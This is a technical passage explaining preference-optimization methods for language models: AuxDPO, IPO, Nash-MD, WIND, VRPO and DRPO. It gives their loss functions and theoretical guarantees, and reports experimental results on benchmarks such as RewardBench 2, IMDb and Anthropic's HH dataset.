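For a language model, AuxDPO has one extra variable for each response in the training data, so n pairs add 2n variables. The loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(g_i + δ_w,i − δ_l,i) + λ · ‖(1/2n) Σ (δ_w,i ∇log π_ref(y_w,i | x_i) + δ_l,i ∇log π_ref(y_l,i | x_i))‖²

where g_i is DPO's reward gap for pair i. The second term penalises any δ that leaves the null space. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply this penalty within each batch, because the gradients for the whole dataset would take too much memory. They also limit each variable to between −1 and 1 and add a small term that pushes δ away from zero. On most of the GPUs used for an 8-billion-parameter model, training reserved 81 GiB of memory, against 26 GiB for DPO.

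The proof for AuxDPO gives every possible response its own variable, so there are far more variables than parameters and the null space is large. But a real dataset contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, the only δ that satisfies the constraint exactly is zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The practical method therefore works only because it enforces the constraint loosely, which the proof does not cover.

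### Results for AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B to compare AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that adds a penalty to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. One test set was RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. The other came from MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong answer as the rejected one. They measured how often the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. For in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest. For out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset.

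The table gives the percentage change in this accuracy from the untuned model, for the two smaller models:

| Model and test | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro, in-domain | 39.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro, out-of-domain | 6.3 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2, in-domain | 77.2 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2, out-of-domain | 14.1 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
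| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro, in-domain | 53.1 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro, out-of-domain | 11.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2, in-domain | 55.1 | 53.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2, out-of-domain | −8.2 | −8.2 | −6.3 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO did best in seven of the eight rows, and the largest differences were out of domain on RewardBench 2. In that setting, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 32.4% with AuxDPO, 19.9% with DPOP and 14.3% with DPO.

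In a separate test, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions. It got 25.4% right before fine-tuning. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% right with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were closer together, at 46.6% with DPO, 47.2% with IPO, 48.3% with DPOP and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

All these figures are accuracies, so they don't measure whether people, or an LLM judge, would prefer the open-ended answers of a model trained with AuxDPO. The comparison also leaves out two-step RLHF, so it doesn't test the claim that AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution in a real language model. Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last block of the network, or a small adapter inside it, AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO. Such restricted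 policies can express fewer rewards, so the projection should cause more harm.

### Other ways DPO can go wrong

A policy that could express every reward would avoid the projection problem, but a bad reference policy could still leave it favouring the worse answer, as in the earlier example of a ten-to-one bias. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the general condition:

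log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ≤ −Δr*/β

where Δr* is the true reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response.

Two-step RLHF shares this problem even with a perfect reward model, so fixing it requires changing the objective. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues add explicit constraints to RLHF that make the policy respect the preferences, and derive two direct methods from the constrained version. They report state-of-the-art results for the simpler method, CPO, but acknowledge that it still needs tests with larger models. They also acknowledge that E-CPOC, which has the stronger guarantee, needs its own experiments.

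DPO also assumes that a sigmoid curve converts reward gaps into preference probabilities, which can be wrong. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the curve from the data instead. In its most distorted simulations, a gap of 1 produces only a 56% preference, while a gap of 2 produces 94%. Under the sigmoid, these percentages would imply gaps of 0.24 and 2.76. The responses would still be ranked correctly, but the trained policy would move too little for the first pair and too far for the second.

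### Maximising the chance of winning

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies two approximations in RLHF: that scores can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model remains accurate on the new responses a policy produces. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first. The paper introduces identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning:

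J(π) = P(π ≻ μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data, often the reference policy itself. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows for that case, this is the ordinary RLHF objective with a particular reward: a response's average chance of beating one from the reference policy. The optimal policy is therefore

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ μ | x)/β)

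IPO reaches it without a reward model or reinforcement learning, by minimising a squared loss over the comparisons:

L_IPO(π) = E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))²]

where h(y, y′) = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)).

The target has the same size for every pair, but its average over many comparisons still reflects the strength of the preference. If y beats y′ with probability p, the target for h(y, y′) is 1/(2β) with probability p and −1/(2β) otherwise, so its average is (p − 1/2)/β. Since h is the difference between a term for y and a term for y′, the best fit sets each response's term to its average target over the opponents in the data. This average is (P(y ≻ μ | x) − 1/2)/β, which gives the optimal policy above.

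In practice, IPO differs from DPO most when raters agree. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. No finite reward gap predicts a 100% preference, so DPO keeps increasing the gap and eventually always answers A, whatever the value of β. IPO instead uses how often each answer beats a response drawn from the reference policy, which is 75% for A and 25% for B, so with β = 0.5 the policy picks A 73% of the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which looks unanimous even when people are divided. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a separate reward model tends to smooth out such labels, and that DPO loses this regularisation.

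*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that IPO resists overoptimization because a winning probability can't exceed 1, while DPO's implied reward has no limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty. This limit means that IPO can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β). However, experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed that IPO can still overoptimize.

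Dropping the reward also doesn't make up for a limited policy. In the three-response example with unequal counts, IPO made the same mistake as DPO but moved the policy less. Its smaller target limited the damage there, but it also limited the gain when the counts were equal.

The reference policy affects IPO in two ways. First, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that the loss for a single labelled pair is zero when the policy's log-odds for the preferred response equal the reference policy's plus 1/(2β). If the reference favours the rejected response by ten to one, a policy with zero loss still favours it too unless β is below about 0.22. Second, the loss trains the policy to produce responses that are preferred over those in the data. If a different model wrote those responses, IPO improves the policy relative to that model instead of the reference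 policy. Xu and colleagues therefore class IPO as robust to a wrong preference model but not to a wrong reference policy.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's optimal policy in terms of the preferences, the reference policy and how often each response appears in the data. DPO's optimal policy also exists and is unique, but in general it is given only as the solution of an optimization problem. For both methods, changing which responses people compare can change the resulting policy even if nobody's preferences change.

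Comparisons also provide little information about how large a preference is when one response nearly always wins. A reward gap of 5 produces a 99.3% preference and a gap of 6 a 99.8% preference, so telling them apart takes many labels. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add ratings, which record how much better the chosen response was. With Zephyr 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as reference models, they measured win rates against the reference on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks. Their two main rating-based versions of DPO had the highest average win rates, ahead of DPO and IPO. A rating-based version of IPO did less well than the better of the two. Since DPO and IPO did not use the ratings, the comparison with them mainly shows the value of the extra information. The paper's guarantees also assume that the policy can express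 the optimum for any bounded reward, which is the assumption that Gopalan and colleagues reject.

### Why a cycle calls for a mixture

IPO makes no assumption about where preferences come from, but it still reduces each response to one number, its average chance of winning. This is a serious limitation when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No scores fit these preferences, because each majority requires a gap of 0.69 between scores, but the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero.

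If the data contain the three responses equally often, their averages tie and IPO leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. If response 2 appears twice as often as the others, response 1 has the highest average. As β approaches zero, IPO's policy always gives response 1, even though two thirds of people prefer response 3 to response 1.

A general preference model can represent the cycle because it takes both responses as input and returns the probability that one beats the other. Two numbers per response, instead of one, are enough here. If the responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, and the log-odds of y over y′ are y₁y′₂ − y₂y′₁, where the subscripts mark the coordinates, then each response beats the next one around the circle with probability two thirds. Exchanging two responses reverses the sign, as it should, and the log-odds need not add up to zero around the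 circle.

Even with a perfect preference model, there is no best single response, because each one loses to another by two to one. A policy that mixes them can avoid this. If it gives the responses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, their chances of beating it are

response 1: 1/2 + (p₂ − p₃)/6

response 2: 1/2 + (p₃ − p₁)/6

response 3: 1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/6

These are all at most one half only if p₂ ≤ p₃, p₃ ≤ p₁ and p₁ ≤ p₂, so p₁, p₂ and p₃ must be equal. A policy that gives each response a third of the time ties with every opponent, and any other policy loses to at least one.

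A change in preferences can affect the mixture unexpectedly. If 90% of people, instead of two thirds, prefer response 1 to response 2, the probabilities that avoid defeat become 23%, 23% and 55%. The probability of response 3 rises because it beats response 1, which would now win more often for a competing policy.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues make this idea into a training objective. They look for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

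π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is a game in which one player chooses π and the other chooses π′. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the comparisons against any opponent.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a policy also represents a divided population better. In their example, three groups have different preferences among three responses, and these preferences again form a cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, the reward model ranks one response first, and training without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives that response. If the same group is slightly larger, the policy always gives a different one. The equilibrium policy changes smoothly with the group's size. When the group is 32% of the population, the policy gives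 the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. However, people in every group still receive a response at random.

To keep the policy close to the reference, they subtract β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the first player's payoff and add the same penalty for the opponent. The resulting game has a single equilibrium, which satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β)

This is IPO's formula with the policy itself as the opponent, so the equilibrium no longer depends on which responses were in the data.

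Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. Against a policy that always gives response 1, the best reply is response 3. The best reply to response 3 is response 2, and the best reply to response 2 is response 1, so training against the latest opponent can cycle. Older algorithms deal with this by averaging all past policies, which is impractical when each one is a large language model. Munos and colleagues instead propose Nash-MD, which uses a blend of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The proof assumes that policies can take any form and that each step uses exact preferences. With β = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps.

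For language models, each training step samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent. The reward is the probability, under the preference model, that the policy's response is preferred to the opponent's.

Munos and colleagues tested several versions of their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version trained against an opponent that included the reference policy with a weight of 0.125, and it won 59.8% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF. Self-play, which gave the reference no weight, won 48.9%. A policy trained only against the fixed reference won 94.3% of comparisons with that reference but 14.8% against RLHF, so learning to beat one weak opponent did not prepare it well for a stronger one. They caution that the experiment does not show that their approach is better, because the preference model and the reward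 model were different networks, possibly of different quality, and they did not tune the settings of each method.

Later work connects these games to training methods that take less compute. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* applies IPO's squared loss to newly labeled pairs of responses that the policy generates during training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to seeking a Nash equilibrium through self-play. It also extends IPO to problems with constraints and proves guarantees for finite data. Its online version does not need the original comparisons to cover the trained policy's responses.

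In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that repeatedly replacing a policy with its own best-of-n version leads to the equilibrium of a game closely related to the win-rate game. Their method, WIND, solves the win-rate game directly, which avoids sampling many responses at each round. It matched or outperformed J-BOND, an earlier method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. But the winner in their formulation is still the response that a reward model scores higher. Such preferences cannot form a cycle, and any error in the reward model's ranking carries over into the game.

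### The cost of dropping the reward

Scoring 16 responses with a reward model takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120. Training can use fewer comparisons by sampling an opponent for each response, but this requires generating the opponent's responses too and makes the reward noisier. Some algorithms for solving games also keep an extra copy of the policy in memory. To save memory, WIND uses an algorithm that does not.

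Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how common and how strong cycles are in real preferences. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but a population can have them even if no individual does. If the cycles are weak or rare, a good reward model loses little. Maximising the reward also solves the game if Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the policy can take any form, and there is no KL penalty.

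A more basic objection is that the preference model is also a learned proxy. Munos and colleagues expect it to depend less on the training responses than a reward model does, because it predicts only the outcome of each comparison, not how a response ranks among all the others. A perfect preference model would not depend on them at all. They acknowledge that a model trained on limited data is still less accurate on responses unlike those in its training data, and training the policy can lead it towards such responses. If the preference model overrates confident or lengthy answers, the equilibrium policy will favour them too. Limiting the model's output to between 0 and 1 limits the size of any single error, but a consistent error on one kind of answer can still determine the equilibrium.

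Xu and colleagues classify methods built on a general preference model as robust to a wrong reference policy but not to a wrong preference model. They classify IPO the other way around. Their own method, DRPO, and Ye and colleagues' VRPO can use a general preference model as one of two sources of information, so neither source has to be right on its own.

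## Correcting the training loss with a second preference model

Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO; Ye and colleagues, 2025) and doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO; Xu and colleagues, 2025) both use a second preference model without relying on it completely. They compare the model's predictions with raters' actual choices and use the differences to correct an estimate. In VRPO this is an estimate of the loss used to fit the scores, and in DRPO it is an estimate of how often the trained policy's response beats the reference policy's. Both methods come from a group centred on the statistics department of the London School of Economics, and the two papers share four authors.

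### The three terms of VRPO's loss

In VRPO, the primary model is the one a developer would train anyway, either a reward model or, as in DPO, the policy itself. Before training it, Ye and colleagues fit an auxiliary preference model to the same comparisons. The auxiliary model can be a general preference model or a reward model with more parameters than the primary one.

For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂, let z be 1 if the rater chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. Let ℓ(y₁, y₂, z) be the primary model's usual loss on that comparison, and g(y₁, y₂) the auxiliary model's probability that y₁ wins. Averaging the loss over both possible labels gives a predicted loss:

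ℓ_g(y₁, y₂) = g(y₁, y₂) · ℓ(y₁, y₂, 1) + (1 − g(y₁, y₂)) · ℓ(y₁, y₂, 0)

VRPO then minimises

L_VRPO = E_data[ℓ(y₁, y₂, z)] − E_data[ℓ_g(y₁, y₂)] + E_ref[ℓ_g(y₁*, y₂*)]

Here E_data is the average over the dataset, and E_ref is the average over the same prompts with new pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. Computing the ordinary loss requires the raters' labels. Computing the predicted loss requires no labels, only the auxiliary model and, for new pairs, a reference policy that generates responses in the same way as the policy that produced the dataset's responses.

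### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Raters lean towards the answer they see first, so they choose A 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this, because its scores predict the same probability in both orders. Its best fit with unlimited data is 75%.

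Among 100 pairs from the reference policy, about 50 contain the same answer twice. These have a reward gap of zero whatever the scores are, so they don't affect the fit. Of the rest, on average 25 show A first and 25 show B first. Suppose that chance produces 30 and 20 instead. If raters choose at their usual rates, A wins 27 + 12 = 39 of these 50 comparisons, and the ordinary loss fits a win rate of 78% for A.

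An accurate auxiliary model also predicts 39 wins in this sample, so subtracting its predicted loss on the data removes the effect of the uneven split. Adding its predicted loss on new pairs restores the wins that an even split would give, 22.5 + 15 = 37.5 out of 50, so the fit returns to 75%.

Over many datasets, the two orders appear equally often, so the two added terms cancel on average. This is true for any auxiliary model, because both terms use the same predictions and differ only in where the pairs come from. But a bad auxiliary model can add noise. If it predicts that A wins 10% of the time when first and 40% when second, VRPO's fit to the uneven sample is 81%, which is further from 75% than the ordinary fit.

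With an accurate auxiliary model, the estimate still depends on how individual raters happened to choose, but no longer on which pairs happened to be in the dataset. For about 50 informative comparisons, the variance of the ordinary estimate is 0.75 × 0.25/50 = 0.00375. VRPO's is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, divided by 50, which is 0.0033. This 12% reduction in variance lowers the typical error from 6.1 to 5.7 percentage points. If raters chose A 75% of the time in both orders, VRPO would not reduce the variance.

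The cancellation fails if the specified reference policy is wrong. Suppose this policy gives A 90% of the time, so only 18 of 100 new pairs contain both answers. Suppose also that the auxiliary model predicts a 70% win for A in either order. With unlimited data, VRPO then settles on an 84% win probability for A. Correcting either the reference policy or the auxiliary model brings this back to 75%. With the same wrong reference policy and an auxiliary model that always predicts 50%, the loss has no minimum, and training would widen the reward gap indefinitely.

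### One-stage and two-stage versions

In the two-stage version, the primary model is a separate reward model. Developers fit it with the VRPO loss, then run PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty as usual.

The one-stage version puts the reward that DPO expresses through the policy into the three terms, which gives a corrected DPO loss. The new responses come from the fixed reference policy rather than the policy being trained, so developers can generate them before training.

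In the one-stage version, the reference policy supplies the new pairs and also appears inside the reward. An accurate auxiliary model makes up for the reference policy's errors only in supplying the pairs. Errors in the reference probabilities still carry over to the trained policy through DPO's formula for the reward, even when VRPO fits the preferences perfectly.

### What VRPO guarantees

Let θ̄ be the parameters that the ordinary loss would reach with unlimited data. If the primary model can represent the true preferences, θ̄ reproduces them. Otherwise, θ̄ gives only the best fit available.

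Ye and colleagues first prove that VRPO is doubly robust, meaning that when the primary model can represent the true preferences, VRPO also leads to θ̄ with unlimited data if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is right. This result does not hold when the primary model is misspecified and the reference policy is wrong. The best fit then depends on how often each pair appears, as with DPO, and the new pairs appear in the wrong proportions. Reweighting can also help. In the three-response example, almost all the comparisons were between responses 1 and 3. Sampling new pairs from the even reference policy and predicting their outcomes accurately would give all three pairs equal weight.

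The second theorem concerns variance and assumes that the reference policy is right. Write θ̂ for the ordinary estimate from n comparisons and θ̃ for VRPO's. Leaving out factors that depend on the curvature of the loss,

Var(θ̂) − Var(θ̃) = (1/n) A⁻¹HA⁻¹ + O((d/n)^(3/2)) + O(‖g − p*‖²/n)

where d is the number of parameters, p* the true preference function and A the curvature of the expected loss at θ̄. The matrix H measures how much the average gradient of the loss varies from pair to pair. In the example, that gradient is −0.15 when A comes first and 0.15 when B does. Its mean square, 0.0225, is exactly the difference between the ordinary variance per comparison, 0.1875, and VRPO's, 0.165.

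H can never make VRPO worse, but it is zero if the reference policy always gives the same response, since every pair is then identical. It is also zero if the primary model is correctly specified, because the average gradient is then zero for every pair. VRPO therefore has no asymptotic advantage when the usual assumptions hold.

The other two terms matter in practice. The auxiliary model's error enters at the rate 1/n, the same rate as the gain, so a fixed error could cancel the gain no matter how much data there is. Ye and colleagues require this error to shrink as the data grow. The term in d/n is small only if comparisons greatly outnumber parameters, but their film review experiment uses 250,000 prompts and a model with about 500 million parameters. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the correction works than for predicting how much it helps a language model.

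The third theorem turns variance into lost reward. Let J(θ) be the expected true reward of the policy that θ produces, and R(θ) its shortfall from the best possible policy. Then

E[R(θ̃)] = R(θ̄) + ½ trace(Var(θ̃) · (−∇²J(θ̄))) + O(n^(−3/2))

and the same formula holds for θ̂ with its own variance. The term R(θ̄) is the loss due to misspecification itself, and it is identical for VRPO and for the method that VRPO corrects. Only the variance term shrinks. With more data, both variance terms approach zero and both methods end up with the same shortfall. In the example, both converge to 75%, which is wrong for either order, and VRPO merely varies less around that figure. VRPO makes better use of limited data when the reward model is wrong, but it does not make the reward model less wrong.

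The proof also assumes that θ̄ gives the highest expected reward of any policy in the class, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. In the one-stage version, the KL weight alone can make this assumption false. In the first example in this reference, a correct model with β = 0.5 led to a policy that chose the better answer 88% of the time, but always choosing it would give a higher expected reward. Without the assumption, the formula has an extra term that depends on the estimator's bias. Ye and colleagues show that the bound on this term is smaller for VRPO, but this does not show that VRPO's policy has a higher expected reward.

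### Three ways to estimate a win probability

Like IPO, DRPO aims to maximise the win probability P(π ≻ π_ref) rather than fit scores. This probability is hard to estimate for a new policy when raters have compared only old responses.

The direct method asks a preference model. It draws a response y from the policy, pairs it with each of the two responses in the dataset, and averages the predictions:

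p_DM = ½ E[g(y, y₁) + g(y, y₂)]

This is right if the preference model is right. Importance sampling instead uses the raters' labels and gives more weight to responses that the policy favours:

p_IS = ½ E[w(y₁) · z + w(y₂) · (1 − z)], where w(y) = π(y | x)/π̂_ref(y | x)

The hat on π̂_ref marks it as the developer's version of the reference policy, which may differ from the one that produced the data. If π̂_ref is right, the weights convert an average over reference responses into an average over the policy's responses without needing a preference model.

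DRPO combines the two:

p_DR = p_DM + ½ E[(w(y₁) − w(y₂)) · (z − g(y₁, y₂))]

The difference z − g is the part of the rater's choice that the preference model failed to predict. If the model is right, these differences average to zero and the direct estimate needs no correction. If the model is wrong but the reference policy is right, the weighted differences add up to exactly the error in the direct estimate. Xu and colleagues borrow this construction from the study of treatment effects, where one model predicts which patients get a treatment, another predicts their outcomes, and the estimate is consistent if either model is right. For language models, the reference policy replaces the first model because it determines which responses raters see.

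### Why the errors multiply

In the earlier example with two answers, people prefer A 73% of the time, regardless of the order in which the answers appear. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the trained policy gives A 88% of the time, so the trained policy's true win probability against the reference policy is 58.7%. Suppose that the preference model predicts 50% instead of 73%, and that the developer's reference policy gives A 60% of the time instead of 50%.

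| Estimate | Preference model wrong | Reference policy wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 50.0% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| Importance sampling | 58.7% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Doubly robust | 58.7% | 58.7% | 56.7% |

The correct weights are 1.76 for A and 0.24 for B, and the wrong reference policy makes them 1.47 and 0.30. The remaining error in the doubly robust estimate is

0.25 × (0.73 − 0.50) × [(1.47 − 0.30) − (1.76 − 0.24)] = −0.02

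The error remaining in the corrected loss is the preference model's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so it is zero if either is zero. Halving both reduces it to about a quarter.

A product of two errors can be large. If the developer's reference policy gave A only 10% of the time, the weight for A would be 8.8, and the doubly robust estimate would be 99.8%. The direct method, with the same bad preference model, would still give 50%.

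### How DRPO's bounds compare with those for PPO and DPO

Write δ_ref for the root mean squared error of the ratio π̂_ref/π_ref, and δ_g for that of the preference model. With n comparisons, Xu and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate is

V/n + O(δ_g/n) + O(δ_ref/n) + O(δ_ref² · δ_g²)

where V/n is the smallest error that any regular estimator can achieve for this problem. Only the last term survives as n grows, and it vanishes if either model is right. If both models improve with more data, and the product δ_ref · δ_g shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimate approaches the best achievable accuracy.

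Choosing the policy with the highest estimate carries the product over to training. When Bradley-Terry holds and the policy class contains the best policy, the shortfall in expected reward has the following upper bounds, with δ_r for the error of the reward model and v for the complexity of the policy class:

| Method | Upper bound on the shortfall, up to constants |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + δ_ref · δ_r |
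| PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + δ_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + δ_ref |

PPO's bound includes the full error of the reward model and DPO's bound includes the full error of the reference policy, while DRPO's bound includes only the product of the two errors. When the Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't hold, Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound on DRPO's loss in win probability, with δ_g in place of δ_r. A constant error in either model then doesn't prevent the loss from approaching zero, as long as the other model is correct and β shrinks towards zero.

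The DPO bound needs stronger conditions than the other two. The reference policy must give every response at least some fixed probability, and the best response must have a reward at least c higher than the second best. Few language models could meet the first condition, since there are so many possible responses.

The constants also matter. All these results assume coverage, meaning that the ratios π/π_ref and π/π̂_ref never exceed 1/ε, for some fixed ε > 0. In the proofs, the error product in DRPO's bound is divided by ε, while PPO's reward error is divided only by √ε. Ignoring other constants, DRPO's error term is smaller only if the reference policy's error, δ_ref, is below √ε. For example, if the ratios can reach 100, then ε is 0.01 and δ_ref must be below about 0.1.

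A ratio of 100 is not extreme for a long response. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the reference does, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Xu and colleagues therefore clip the ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5 in training. Over 200 tokens, a ratio of 2.5 is an average increase of less than half a percent per token. In the example with the badly wrong reference policy, clipping would lower the estimate from 99.8% to 63.6%. But it also changes ratios that were accurate, so the raters' labels no longer fully correct a wrong preference model. Xu and colleagues describe the range as "fairly casual" and list the variance of the ratios among the method's limitations.

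### How DRPO trains a policy

At each step, the policy generates two or three new responses to a prompt. The preference model predicts each one's chance of being preferred to a response from the dataset, and training makes each new response more likely in proportion to that chance. This part resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with a preference model as the reward.

The correction acts on the responses in the dataset. If a rater chose a response that the preference model had given a 30% chance of being chosen, the unexplained part is 0.7, and training raises that response's probability by an amount that depends on both the unexplained part and the clipped ratio. If the model had given it a 95% chance, the unexplained part is 0.05 and the response's probability changes little. Training also uses each comparison with its responses swapped, so the rejected response becomes less likely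 by the same rule. A KL penalty with weight 0.04 keeps the policy near π̂_ref.

DRPO therefore needs new text from the policy throughout training, as PPO does. One-stage VRPO needs only text from the fixed reference policy.

### Tests with known preferences

Both papers test double robustness on film reviews from IMDb because a sentiment classifier can stand in for the true preferences there. The model receives the first five words of a review and has to write a positive continuation.

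Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 0.5B on reviews and generated two continuations for each of 250,000 openings. The true reward was the classifier's probability that a review is positive, and they drew the preference labels from a Bradley-Terry model. The labels were noisy because this reward lies between 0 and 1, so even a perfectly positive review would beat a perfectly negative one only 73% of the time. They made the auxiliary model wrong by reversing the true preferences, and the reference policy wrong by using the model from before fine-tuning. With both right, VRPO's average reward was about 0.95 at most of the sampling temperatures. With one wrong, it ranged from 0.8 to 0.95, and with both wrong it fell below 0.8.

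Another result fits the theory less well. Ye and colleagues also built the auxiliary model from DPO's own estimated rewards, so it contained no better information about preferences. The primary model was correctly specified, so VRPO should have done about as well as DPO, but it did better. They suspect this is because DPO had estimated the preferences poorly, and its predicted probabilities were indeed far from the true ones. VRPO also generally earned more reward at the same KL divergence, even when they lowered DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.05 and 0.02. Some of VRPO's advantage must therefore come from something other than the variance reduction in the theorem, possibly from training on extra responses with predicted probabilities instead of single labels.

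Xu and colleagues tested the estimate without training a policy on it. They trained a 125-million-parameter model with DPO and estimated how often it beat its reference policy; the true figure was 68.1%. Over 500 simulations, the estimate barely improved beyond 800 comparisons when both models were wrong, but having either model right reduced the error substantially.

They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 7B. The wrong preference model here gave random probabilities, and the wrong reference policy was again the model before fine-tuning. Taking square roots of the published mean squared errors gives typical errors in percentage points:

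| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Preference model wrong | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Reference policy wrong | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Both wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 20.8 | 21.4 |

When the preference model is correct, the error keeps falling even though the reference policy is wrong, as the theory predicts. With a wrong preference model and a correct reference policy, the error stops falling at about 13 points, although the theory predicts that it approaches zero. Clipping may be the reason. Xu and colleagues capped the ratios at 100 in this case, which is much looser than the cap in training but still leaves a bias if some ratios are larger. Whatever the reason, the labels corrected a bad preference model less than the unclipped formula implies.

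### VRPO on Anthropic's dialogue data

For real preferences, both papers use Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of dialogues and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4o-mini judged the results, with the two responses presented in random order.

On HH, Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that it would imitate the source of the comparisons. They used this model as the reference policy. The auxiliary model was a general preference model with the same base model and training data, so VRPO had no additional human labels. The table gives the first-named method's win rate, in percent, at five sampling temperatures. VR-PPO is the two-stage version of VRPO with PPO.

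| Comparison | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the supervised model | 89 | 85 | 84 | 81 | 81 |
| VRPO against the supervised model | 95 | 95 | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| VRPO against DPO | 79 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 78 |
| DPO with hinge loss against DPO | 42 | 44 | 46 | 40 | 44 |
| VRPO against DPO with hinge loss | 83 | 83 | 84 | 84 | 81 |
| VR-PPO against PPO | 48 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 64 |

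The paper includes comparisons with hinge loss because VRPO used a hinge loss on HH, where the cross-entropy loss had made its gradients explode. Switching DPO to a hinge loss made it slightly worse, so the hinge loss alone doesn't explain VRPO's lead. The theorems don't cover this experiment because they assume that the loss has a second derivative everywhere, which the hinge loss does not have.

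The two-stage results are much closer. With PPO, policies trained on a VRPO reward model won between 48% and 64% of comparisons against policies trained on an ordinary one. With GRPO, they won 52%, 59% and 77% at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The theorems apply equally to both versions of VRPO, so they don't explain why the lead over DPO is so much larger. Part of the difference may be because DPO is a weak baseline, as the IMDb results also suggest.

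On TL;DR, VRPO beat DPO and the supervised model by modest margins. Ye and colleagues attribute the small gains to the reference policy, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that had learned only from human-preferred summaries and so did not match the source of the comparisons. They also told the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to prefer the shorter summary if it kept the main idea, because the judge otherwise favoured irrelevant detail. For dialogue, they asked it only which response was more helpful.

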